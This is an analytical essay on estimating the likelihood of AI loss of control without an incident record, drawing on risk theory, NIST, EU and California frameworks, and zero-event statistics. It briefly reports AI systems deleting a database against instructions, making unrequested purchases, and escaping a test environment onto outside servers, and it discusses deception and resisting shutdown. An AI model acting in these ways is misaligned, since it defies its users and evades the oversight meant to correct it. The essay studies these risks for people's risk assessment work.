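# Measuring AI risks that have no incident history

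## What it means to measure a risk that has not yet happened

Risk assessment is the part of risk management in which an organisation estimates how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Insurers and airlines do much of this by counting past accidents, dividing by the number of policies or flights, and projecting the rate forward. Developers of general-purpose AI (systems that can perform a wide range of tasks) now have to assess some harms for which there is no record of past cases. One is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. Because no catastrophe of this kind has occurred, an assessor estimating its likelihood has to decide what that likelihood measures and what to base it on other than past cases.

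### Likelihood, severity and the missing scenario

Frameworks for AI usually describe risk in terms of likelihood and severity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes risk management as identifying, assessing and reducing the likelihood and severity of risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes risk assessment in terms of the same two quantities. The familiar risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other, and some AI developers include a basic one in their safety frameworks. Its entries may be numbers or only words. Paté-Cornell, writing for the Hoover Institution in 2025, distinguishes quantitative analysis, which computes the probability and consequences of failure scenarios, from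 qualitative analysis, which generally ends in adjectives such as "small".

The pair leaves out something that matters a good deal when nothing has happened yet, namely the event whose likelihood is in question. With car accidents everyone knows what the event is. With loss of control, two assessors may write down different numbers because they have different events in mind. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, put the event back. They treated a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what follows if it does. Each answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ a measure of the damage. The risk is the whole set of them:

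R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick also objected to the common formula that defines risk as probability times consequence, because multiplication can give a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance the same value. A one in 10,000 chance of losing $10 trillion has an expected cost of $1 billion, the same as a certain loss of $1 billion, but no government would prepare for the two in the same way. They preferred a curve that shows, for any level of damage, the probability of damage at least that large. To draw it, the analyst ranks the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting with the worst.

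Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of accidents at nuclear plants, had complained that any list of scenarios is finite and that the real worry is whatever nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding a category called "other" and asking what probability to assign it. They conceded that this looks like a logical trick, but it requires the analyst to estimate a probability that would otherwise be treated as zero. The category should probably get more weight for AI agents than for reactors, because engineers know a reactor's parts, while most of the ways an AI agent could escape human control are still conjecture.

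### Two meanings of probability

Kaplan and Garrick also argue that risk depends on what the observer knows. In their example, somebody in Los Angeles had put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said there was no risk in reaching inside, while anyone who knew about the snake would have said there was a great deal. Kaplan and Garrick hold that neither is misjudging some absolute risk.

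That view relies on a particular notion of probability, which they distinguish from frequency, though both are called probability. A frequency is the outcome of repeated trials, such as the number of turbine failures in a given number of years of operation. They use "probability" to mean a degree of belief, a numerical measure of someone's state of knowledge. Observing a frequency requires repeated trials, which for accidents means an incident history, but a person can form a degree of belief without them by weighing evidence of any kind.

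Degrees of belief can sound too vague for an official document, so Kaplan and Garrick give them a scale based on a blind draw from a basket of 1,000 well-mixed, numbered coupons. Giving a horse a 0.632 probability of winning tomorrow's race means being as confident that it will win as that the draw will produce number 632 or lower. Likewise, an assessor who gives a catastrophe a probability of 1 in 10,000 expects it as much as drawing the one marked coupon from a basket of 10,000.

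Comparison with the basket defines what the number means but doesn't show that it is accurate, since an ignorant assessor can make the comparison as easily as a well-informed one. Kaplan and Garrick draw on the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that two idealised reasoners with the same total knowledge must assign the same probability. On this view, a degree of belief depends on the assessor's information but not on their personality. Real assessors, however, seldom share all their background knowledge. On loss of control, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that experts disagree about future AI capabilities, how systems will tend to behave and how people will deploy them. A probability given without the information behind it therefore leaves other assessors very little to check.

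Frequency does not disappear from the picture, because an assessor can be uncertain about a frequency. Kaplan and Garrick imagine undertaking the same course of action a great many times and asking how often the scenario would occur. Call that unknown frequency φ. The assessor spreads belief over its possible values with a probability density p(φ), and the probability for the next trial is the average:

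P = ∫ φ p(φ) dφ

Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that a catastrophe's yearly rate is 1 in 100,000, and assigns the remaining 10 per cent to a rate of 1 in 1,000. The average rate is about 1 in 9,200. More than nine-tenths of that average comes from the rate the assessor thinks unlikely, but a reader who sees only the average cannot tell. This is one reason Kaplan and Garrick wanted a family of risk curves, one for each level of confidence, instead of a single curve.

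Kaplan and Garrick say that people who refuse to use probability because they have too little data misunderstand it, since probability is the science of handling a lack of data, whereas statistics is the science of handling data. They seem right about the concept of probability, but it does not follow that every degree of belief should be included in a risk assessment, or that a framework that takes its likelihoods from past incidents can include one.

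### Loss of control and its degrees

"Loss of control" is an even looser term than "probability". *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss-of-control events from open sources, quotes an AI policy practitioner who finds the term "poorly defined to date", and notes that it technically includes a chatbot getting round a guardrail. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Taken literally, this wording covers events that have already happened. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, mention a coding system that wiped a company's production database after being told to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

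The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term "loss of control" for cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and distinguishes these from present-day misbehaviour. Others use the term more broadly, which leads to disputes that are partly about definition. In November 2026, the Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’* quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. Someone using the stricter definition would deny that, but might agree with Russell about every fact.

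A House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate distinguishes two ways of losing control of AI. In passive loss, people stop exercising proper oversight because the decisions are too fast or opaque, or because they trust the system too much. In active loss, the system itself undermines control. Escape by AI agents is a form of active loss.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to distinguish small cases of loss of control from large ones. They found 40 scenarios that at least one leading definition of loss of control would cover, but only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They rated these 12 on severity (how many people the event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun), using economic damage as a proxy for both, and produced a scale of three degrees.

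Deviation covers events that cause limited harm and are easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion. This is based on a 2011 US government assessment, which classed a cyberattack on data as a national-level event at a loss of $1 billion, and is adjusted for inflation. Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction, and the scale ends at $550 trillion. Of the 12 scenarios, eight were Bounded, four were Strict and none were Deviation. Stix and colleagues infer that researchers do not normally mean Deviation events when they write about loss of control.

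A formula turns dollars into a position between 0 and 100:

position = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

On this scale, $1.4 billion scores 62 and $10 trillion scores about 88, well inside Bounded. Because the scale is logarithmic, differences in score understate differences in damage. A breach that cost $10 million would score about 47, more than half the score of the $10 trillion catastrophe, with one-millionth of the damage. The gap between 88 and 100 represents a 55-fold increase, from $10 trillion to $550 trillion.

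A more serious weakness is that Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate on both axes, because the published scenarios contain little about persistence. The graph therefore in effect measures one thing twice. Agents that did little damage would score low even if they had copied themselves beyond anyone's reach. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which deals with emergency response, bases its classification on the distinction that the graph misses, whether control is extremely costly or impossible to regain. An assessor would do well to record that judgement separately from the dollar estimate.

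In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (IBTimes UK, *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, 2026). Other control incidents came to light that year, but by late 2026 no publicly known event had put an AI system beyond recovery or caused harm on the scale of Bounded loss of control, let alone Strict.

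### The evidence that is left

Without a record of catastrophes, an assessor still has several kinds of evidence to work from.

| Kind of evidence | What the assessor examines | What separates it from a probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The absence itself | Time and use that have passed without a catastrophe | The period is short and the systems keep changing |
| Near misses and other control incidents | Smaller breaches that people stopped or contained | Nobody knows what share could have grown into a catastrophe |
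| Tests | What systems can do, and how often they do it without instruction | Test conditions differ from real use |
| Models | A chain of steps from hazard to harm, with a probability for each | Some steps have no data, so judgement fills them in |
| Expert judgement | Probabilities that specialists give | Specialists disagree, and no catastrophe or long record exists to score them against |

Kaplan and Garrick insist that the fact that a scenario has not occurred in all experience so far is evidence like any other, and that Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new information, applies to it in the ordinary way. The strength of that evidence is a separate question.

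The Singapore Consensus calls the assessment of loss of control "more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". It recommends structured methods for anticipating risks that have not yet occurred, like those already used in nuclear safety and flight control. It notes that AI developers have not widely adopted these methods.

Testing is perhaps the closest to measurement in the ordinary sense, but its results too are far from a probability. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception and autonomous replication. Three of them independently rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its findings would carry over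 to real deployment. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which grades the strength and direction of the evidence. They state that it is not an estimate of probability, so it would be a mistake to enter it as "low" in a risk matrix. "Weakly" reflects limitations in the studies, whereas findings that the systems lacked these properties would have moved the verdict towards "implausible". No study scored high on carrying over to real deployment, and for the most dangerous properties perhaps none can, because responsible researchers will not stage a real escape. The systems tested also dated from mid-2025 or earlier.

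### An example to follow

A hypothetical developer builds AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. For its risk assessment, it has to estimate the probability that, within a year, its agents escape its control and cause at least $10 trillion of harm.

"Escape" here means that the agents operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This excludes an agent that breaks out of a test environment but is shut down by staff the next morning. It also excludes a stolen model that does what the thief tells it, because the thief controls it. The harm can be of any kind that can be expressed in dollars, and both the escape and the harm must occur within the twelve months.

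In Kaplan and Garrick's terms the entry is a single point on a risk curve, the probability of damage of $10 trillion or more from one family of scenarios. It has two parts:

P(escape and harm ≥ $10 trillion) = P(escape) × P(harm ≥ $10 trillion, given escape)

The incidents of 2026 are only indirectly relevant to the first part, because the agents involved did not escape in the severe sense. The incidents have very little relevance to the second part.

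Any number that the developer enters this year will have to be a degree of belief, because observing a frequency would take too long. If the true rate of the catastrophe were 1 in 10,000 per developer per year, and twenty developers ran comparable agents, it would occur about once in 500 years. Estimating the rate from incidents would require the agents to stay comparable throughout that time, and nothing about AI development suggests that they would stay comparable for even five years.

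## What the frameworks require when a risk cannot be measured

Whether the developer may enter a degree of belief depends on the framework it follows. In the United States, developers usually refer to voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. A company that offers its most capable models in Europe may also have signed the EU's Code of Practice, and California has a law for the largest developers, SB 53. None of these frameworks requires a past catastrophe before a developer can assess the risk of a future one. They differ in what evidence they accept and what the developer must do with it.

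### Where a likelihood may come from

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers the context and possible impacts, Measure covers the analysis of those impacts, and Manage covers the response. Each function consists of numbered outcomes, such as MAP 5.1, that an organisation is supposed to achieve. The framework is voluntary, so its outcomes bind only organisations that claim to follow the framework.

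Under MAP 5.1, the organisation identifies and documents the likelihood and magnitude of "each identified impact". It may draw on expected use, past uses of AI systems in similar contexts, public incident reports, feedback from people outside the development team, "or other data". A developer that has listed an escape by its agents as a possible impact must therefore document its likelihood, even if there are no incidents to count.

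An expert's probability can reasonably be read as "other data", because the list already includes expected use, which is itself a prediction, and feedback from outsiders, which is often opinion. There is a case for a narrower reading, since lawyers often take a catch-all at the end of a list to cover only things like those already named, and a forecast is not much like an incident report. But NIST also describes the Measure function as using "quantitative, qualitative, or mixed-method tools" and expects that organisations may have to develop new types of measurement. Under MEASURE 1.3, independent assessors or colleagues who did not build the system take part in assessments. The organisation also consults domain experts as its risk tolerance requires, and it would be strange to then refuse their answers as evidence.

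MAP 5.1 seems to allow likelihood estimates based on judgement and forecasts. The best textual evidence against this reading is that NIST lists documentation of risks "based on empirical evidence of incidents" among four things that make the operation of AI systems safer. Nothing suggests that NIST meant this to limit how anyone may estimate a likelihood. However, MAP 5.1 sets no standard for judgement or forecasts, so one employee's hunch and a structured survey of fifty specialists would both satisfy it.

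### Documenting what nobody can measure

Section 1.2.1 of the NIST framework states that risks are hard to measure, quantitatively or qualitatively, when they are not well defined or understood. It adds that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the system poses "either a high or low risk". An assessor who enters "low" or "high" because evidence is lacking therefore departs from the framework.

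The section also describes specific difficulties, several of which closely fit AI agents. Risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real use. Some risks may be latent at an early stage and grow as systems adapt and evolve. Metrics can oversimplify, and people can game them. The section does not list a lack of past cases as a difficulty. Most of the difficulties it lists concern measuring a harm accurately, but someone assessing loss of control first faces the problem that there is no harm to measure.

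Under MEASURE 1.1, the organisation chooses its metrics "starting with the most significant AI risks", and it properly documents the risks that it "will not – or cannot" measure. The developer therefore has to judge which risks are most significant before it has measured any of them. The clause also makes no distinction between risks that a developer cannot measure and risks that it chooses not to measure. A developer that has no way of estimating the probability of an escape can file the same note as one that did not want to pay for the tests. NIST does not define "properly", but proper documentation should at least let the reader tell these two cases apart.

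MEASURE 3.1 calls for organisations to have staff, methods and records in place to regularly identify and track existing, unanticipated and emergent risks. For risks that are difficult to assess with current techniques or that have no metrics yet, MEASURE 3.2 requires only that the organisation has "considered" ways of tracking them, so the duty is weaker for the risks that people understand least. myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-3.2*, an explanatory page for compliance staff, goes further than the clause and recommends systematic tracking methods, including new measurement approaches, as part of regular monitoring. The developer could at least count its control incidents, using the definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA.

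### The exclusion of speculative risks

NIST also publishes profiles, which apply the framework to a particular technology or sector. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile, describes 12 risks, ranging from confabulation, in which a system confidently presents false content, to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Loss of control is not among them. NIST explains that it concentrated on risks with "an existing empirical evidence base" and did not consider "speculative risks" that might arise in more advanced future systems.

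NIST added this exclusion after releasing a public draft in April 2024. The draft already stated that some risks are unknown and others are difficult to estimate, but the corresponding paragraph had no sentence about speculative risks. The draft also had a category called Human-AI Configuration, for harmful arrangements between people and AI systems, and its definition included misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour by the systems. NIST had removed both from the definition by July. An assessor using the draft could have filed two of the suspected causes of loss of control under that category, but the final text has no obvious place for them.

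NIST's profile lists weapons as a risk even though NIST had no case to cite of a biological attack planned with a language model. The profile reports research in which language models gave minimal help with planning such attacks beyond what a search engine provides. NIST's "empirical evidence base" must therefore include studies of what systems can do, even studies with mostly reassuring results. By that standard, loss of control has a fair claim to a place in the next edition. The 19 studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed are the same type of evidence, and the control incidents of 2026 happened after NIST had finished the profile. We can learn little about a catastrophe from this evidence, but the same was true of the evidence on weapons.

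The exclusion limits only what NIST covers in the profile. MAP 5.1 still applies, so a developer that has itself identified escape as a possible impact has to document how likely it is.

NIST said in 2024 that future versions of the profile would add risks as empirical evidence pointed to them, but the revision now under way has other aims. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the main framework, according to a notice on the web edition of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the American Bankers Association and eight other trade associations asked the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, to keep the framework's core structure while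 making its "targeted modifications". None of the announced changes concerns measurement. No revised edition of the framework or the profile is known to have appeared by December 2026, so the wording of 2023 and 2024 still stands.

### What ranking does to an unmeasured risk

The more serious worry about the NIST framework is that a developer may comply with MEASURE 1.1 by documenting a risk it cannot measure, and then do nothing more about it. NIST describes the Manage function as allocating resources to "mapped and measured risks". Under MANAGE 1.2, the organisation prioritises its treatment of documented risks by "impact, likelihood, and available resources or methods". A risk documented without a likelihood cannot be ranked on that criterion, and if nobody knows a good way to treat it, it will rank low on the last criterion as well.

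How far this happens depends on what the assessor enters for likelihood. Suppose the developer's register also contains an ordinary risk, a customer data leak that has an even chance of happening within the year and would cost $20 million. Its expected cost is $10 million. The company's risk matrix multiplies likelihood by impact, each scored from 1 to 5. The leak is "likely" (4) and "moderate" (3), so it scores 12. The assessor can enter the escape, which would cause $10 trillion of harm, in several ways.

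| Entry for the escape | Result | Position against the data leak |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood left blank | No score | Unranked |
| "Rare" (1) and "catastrophic" (5) | 5 | Below it |
| 1 in 10,000, counting harm to everyone | Expected cost of $1 billion | 100 times higher |
| 1 in 10,000, counting only the loss to a company worth $100 billion | Expected cost of $10 million | Level with it |

The matrix ranks the escape below the leak because its impact scale stops at 5. A harm of $10 trillion is 500,000 times as large as one of $20 million, but its impact score is less than twice as high. An assessor who writes "rare" judges the probability without stating a number, and the impact scale then loses most of the information about severity.

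The last row depends on whose losses count. NIST's definition of harm includes harm to society and the planet, so under its framework the developer should count all $10 trillion. But NIST also recommends managing AI risks together with an organisation's other risks, and company-wide registers usually compare risks by the loss to the company. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), a notice of draft guidance on technology risk, promotes describing risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them and allocate resources. That is sensible for most risks, but a company can lose no more than everything it has, so its accounts would leave out any damage from a catastrophe beyond that amount.

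Ranking does not require a precise probability. The expected cost of the escape exceeds that of the leak if its probability is above one in a million:

p × $10 trillion > $10 million, so p > 1/1,000,000

An assessor who thinks the probability is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 can rank the escape first without choosing a value within that range. Only someone confident that the probability is below one in a million would rank the leak first on this comparison. A range is much easier to defend than a single number, and MAP 5.1 leaves the developer free to record one.

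The same arithmetic can also rank an invented scenario above the leak. If the scenario would cause $550 trillion of damage, the top of the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, and has a probability of one in ten million, its expected cost is $55 million. Anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster could put it at the top of the register, and NIST warns that unrealistic expectations about risk can lead organisations to waste scarce resources. This is probably the best reason to ask for empirical evidence. It justifies asking an assessor to show some evidence for each step of a scenario, but not treating every scenario without a precedent as if its probability were zero.

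Several other passages in the NIST framework discourage neglect of unmeasured risks. NIST calls for the most urgent priority for safety risks that could cause serious injury or death, and sets no minimum likelihood. MANAGE 1.3 has the organisation plan responses to high-priority risks "as identified by the MAP function", so a risk can be given high priority before anyone has measured it. MEASURE 2.6 goes further by requiring the developer to demonstrate that the system is safe and that its remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance. The developer cannot demonstrate this without some idea of the risk's likelihood.

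NIST also writes that development and deployment should cease safely where "catastrophic risks are present". It lists this case alongside harms that are imminent or already occurring, so a catastrophic risk can presumably be present when harm is neither. But NIST does not say how probable a catastrophe must be for the risk to count as present. If any probability above zero were enough, nearly all advanced AI development would have to stop, which NIST is unlikely to have intended. NIST also leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance, and it concedes that where people cannot settle on one, a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable.

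Neglect is therefore a real danger under the NIST framework, but mostly because of an earlier choice by the assessor. A developer that states a range, as MAP 5.1 allows, and counts harm to everyone will rank the escape near the top of its list. A developer that only writes "not measurable" can follow much of the same framework and still assign no money to the risk. An outsider reading the documentation would have trouble showing that the second developer broke a rule.

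### The EU Code and its tiers

The EU's Code of Practice leaves the developer less choice. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which are roughly those with large-scale effects on the EU's market or society. The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its Safety and Security chapter, published in 2025, lists four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A signatory therefore cannot set loss of control aside as speculative. One of the chapter's recitals invokes the precautionary principle for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed with the available scientific data.

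Signatories write scenarios for each risk and then gather what the Code calls model-independent information, meaning evidence that does not come from testing the model, such as incident data, literature reviews, forecasts of general trends, and interviews or panels with experts. The Code explicitly mentions forecasts and expert opinion, which avoids the doubt about what "other data" covers in the NIST framework. Signatories also test the model, build a risk model from their scenarios, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, so a matrix entry of "unlikely" for probability and "high" for severity is acceptable.

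The developer's entry for its agents might look like this, with invented contents.

| Step in the Code | What the developer records |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Agents copy themselves to outside servers, keep running there, and cause at least $10 trillion of harm |
| Model-independent information | The control incidents of 2026, interviews with security specialists, a forecast of how capable agents will become |
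| Model evaluations | Tests of whether the agents can obtain servers, copy themselves and resist being shut down |
| Risk model | A chain from an attempted escape to a successful one, then to survival outside, then to harm |
| Risk estimate | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year, resting mainly on expert judgement |
| Risk tier | Agents that can keep themselves running on outside servers for a week without help; not yet reached |
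| Forecast | A model that reaches this tier is likely within 12 to 24 months |

The last two rows have no counterpart among NIST's clauses. For each of the four specified risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers in terms of the model's capabilities. It may add propensities, risk estimates or other metrics. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached. The signatory also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. It may give this estimate as a time range or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for the limits of the evidence, and goes ahead only if it is.

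The worry about ranking has little force here because the signatory decides on each risk separately, so a likely but modest harm cannot push loss of control down a list. The Code achieves this by letting the decision depend on something easier to measure than the probability of a catastrophe. For example, a test can show, at least roughly, whether an agent can run unaided for a week.

The drawback is that the probability estimate may make no difference. Suppose new evidence leads the developer to multiply both ends of its range by ten, to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 a year. If the developer has defined its tiers by capability alone, the model stays in the same tier, and the developer may still judge the risk acceptable. The Code allows developers to build the estimate into their tiers but does not require it. A developer can also set a tier so high that its models will not reach it for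 years. Signatories must justify their tiers to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, so the Office could challenge such a choice.

A smaller difficulty is that the Code's broad definition of loss of control could cover both an agent that staff regain control of the next morning and one that nobody can ever recover. The developer should therefore write a separate scenario for each. Otherwise it will combine a probability based mostly on the minor case with a severity based mostly on the major one, and the resulting risk estimate will not be accurate for either.

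### California's definitions

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was signed in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several kinds of conduct by the model, such as evading the control of its developer or user. A risk can be foreseeable even if no such incident has happened, and the definition does not specify how frequent or probable an incident must be for the risk to be material.

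SB 53 sets a low bar for damage by the standards of the research on loss of control. An incident costing $1.2 billion could count as a catastrophe in California and still be only a Deviation, the mildest degree on the scale of Stix and colleagues. The developer's $10 trillion event is 10,000 times larger than the legal minimum, and an assessment written for SB 53 would have to cover everything in between. The probability of an event in that wider range is presumably higher than the probability of the $10 trillion event, so the developer should not use the same number in both documents.

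Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework describing how they assess whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. They must also address the risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The law does not require a probability or a ranked list. A developer can comply by describing its thresholds and test results, so the result is closer to the EU's tiers than to NIST's ranking.

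SB 53 also defines a "critical safety incident", which developers must report to the state. Three of the four kinds involve actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth requires no injury and covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Over time these reports could supply some of the record that assessors now lack. But they would probably leave out the cases an assessor would most like to count, in which an agent breaks out of its environment without deceiving its developer or hurting anyone.

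### Methods for sparse data

Neither the EU nor California tells developers how to estimate a risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, points out that the Code requires "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that specialists do not agree on what they are. The paper also finds that SB 53 leaves the details of the assessment largely undefined. Without a defined standard, a developer is unlikely to fail but cannot be sure it has complied.

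An older standard, IEC 31010, fills part of the gap. It is the companion on techniques to ISO 31000, the international risk management standard from which NIST adapted its definition of risk. The 2009 edition of IEC 31010 gave three general ways to estimate a probability, which an assessor could use separately or together: extrapolating from relevant historical data, calculating from the parts of a system with a predictive technique, or obtaining an estimate from experts through a structured process. It did not rank the three, so by this standard a probability from expert judgement is an ordinary result of risk assessment.

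The current edition, from 2019, describes about forty techniques and compares them on points such as how much data they need. Several suit an assessor with no incidents to count. In the Delphi technique, specialists give their estimates anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own, which keeps a senior or talkative participant from dominating. A bow-tie diagram places an event such as an escape in the middle, with lines connecting it to its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The assessor marks the safeguards along each line and can see, without estimating any probabilities, where only one stands between a cause and the event. A Bayesian network shows how the probability of each step depends on the steps before it, and lets the assessor combine test results for some steps with judgement for others.

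Engineers and analysts developed most of these techniques for systems very different from AI agents. Jackson and colleagues note that classical methods of this type assume people can identify and specify in advance the ways a system may fail. That assumption suits a machine with well-understood parts much better than a language model working in open-ended surroundings. A technique listed in IEC 31010 is respectable, but it may not give accurate probabilities for loss of control, and no one has the outcome data to check.

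The 2009 edition added a warning about historical data. If an event has been very rare, any estimate of its probability is very uncertain, and if it has never occurred, the assessor cannot assume that it will not occur in future. The developer would do well to copy this warning into its own assessment.

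## What an absence of catastrophes shows

A record without catastrophes is still evidence, and under simple assumptions an assessor can calculate how strong it is. A record of a few years is very weak evidence, and AI agents do not fit the assumptions well.

### The rule of three

Suppose an event has the same probability p in each of n trials, and the result of one trial has no bearing on the others. The probability of getting through all n trials without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean record becomes. Statisticians usually set the upper limit for p at the value where a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

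(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three states that if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a death can exclude, at the 95 per cent level, a death rate above 3 per cent.

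For a continuous risk, the assessor can replace the probability per trial with a yearly rate λ. The chance of t clean years is e^(−λt), and the same steps give an upper limit of 3/t on λ. Suppose the hypothetical developer has run AI agents for four years without a catastrophe. Its upper limit is 3/4, or 0.75 catastrophes a year. At that rate, the probability of at least one catastrophe in any given year is 1 − e^(−0.75), or about 53 per cent, so four clean years rule out only yearly risks higher than that. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000 a year, the developer would need 30,000 clean years. If twenty comparable developers pooled their records, each would need 1,500.

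Counting runs instead of years adds no information, even though agents complete so many runs. Showing that the risk is below one in a million per run takes about three million clean runs, which a large developer might complete quickly. But if its agents complete a million runs a year, a risk of one in a million per run amounts to about one catastrophe a year. Four years without a catastrophe at that pace yield four million clean runs and a limit of 0.75 in a million per run. That equals 0.75 catastrophes a year, the same limit as counting the four years directly.

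### How far the prior decides the answer

The rule of three gives a limit, whereas the developer needs a probability for the coming year. To get one, it can use Bayes' theorem, starting from a prior, which is a distribution of belief over the possible rates before the assessor looks at the record. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked this out for software that has run without failure. They used the gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/b. The prior works roughly like an imaginary record of a failures in b years. After t₀ clean years, the probability of at least one failure in the next t years is

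P = 1 − [(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ

The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice for an analyst who wants to put in as little opinion as possible. The rule behind it gives consistent answers whether the analyst works in failures per year or years per failure. For a rate, it sets a = 1/2 and b = 0, so after four clean years the probability of a failure in the fifth is 1 − √(4/5), or 10.6 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini represented ignorance with a uniform prior, which gives every rate equal weight. The table also includes two assessors who start with an opinion about the rate.

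| Prior | a | b (years) | Catastrophe next year, before the record | Catastrophe next year, after four clean years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 0 | Not defined | 20% |
| Jeffreys | 1/2 | 0 | Not defined | 10.6% |
| Worried assessor | 1 | 10 | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| Confident assessor | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

All four have the same record, but their answers differ by a factor of up to 2,000. Even the two answers that start from ignorance differ by a factor of nearly two. The record barely changed the confident assessor's estimate, which went from 1 in 10,001 to 1 in 10,005. Someone who initially thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the yearly rate was 1 in 1,000, and a 90 per cent chance that it was 1 in 100,000, would lower the 10 per cent to 9.96 per cent after seeing the same record.

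Littlewood and Strigini found the same with a less demanding target. They asked what an observer must believe before a test to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a program has an even chance of running for another million without failure. In their examples, the observer had to put that chance at 46 to 50 per cent before the test began, so the test barely changed the estimate.

The Jeffreys figure is high only because the record is short, so its height does not make it a prudent choice. The same calculation gives a 10.6 per cent chance that a brand of toaster, after four years on the market, will cause a $10 trillion catastrophe next year. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious limits and uninformative priors can backfire in later calculations, and recommends being "candid" instead of conservative by putting all available information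 into the prior. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism of the rule of three compounds when an analyst combines several probabilities. This would happen if the developer multiplied an upper limit for escape by an upper limit for harm and reported the product as its estimate.

### The limits of testing software

Engineers had this problem long before AI agents, because aircraft makers wanted software to run flight controls. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would expect to wait 1,141,550 years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still expect to wait 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini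 reached a similar conclusion from their formula. With a uniform prior, a program that has run for some period without failure has an even chance of running that long again without failure, so an observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours to expect an even chance of a billion more.

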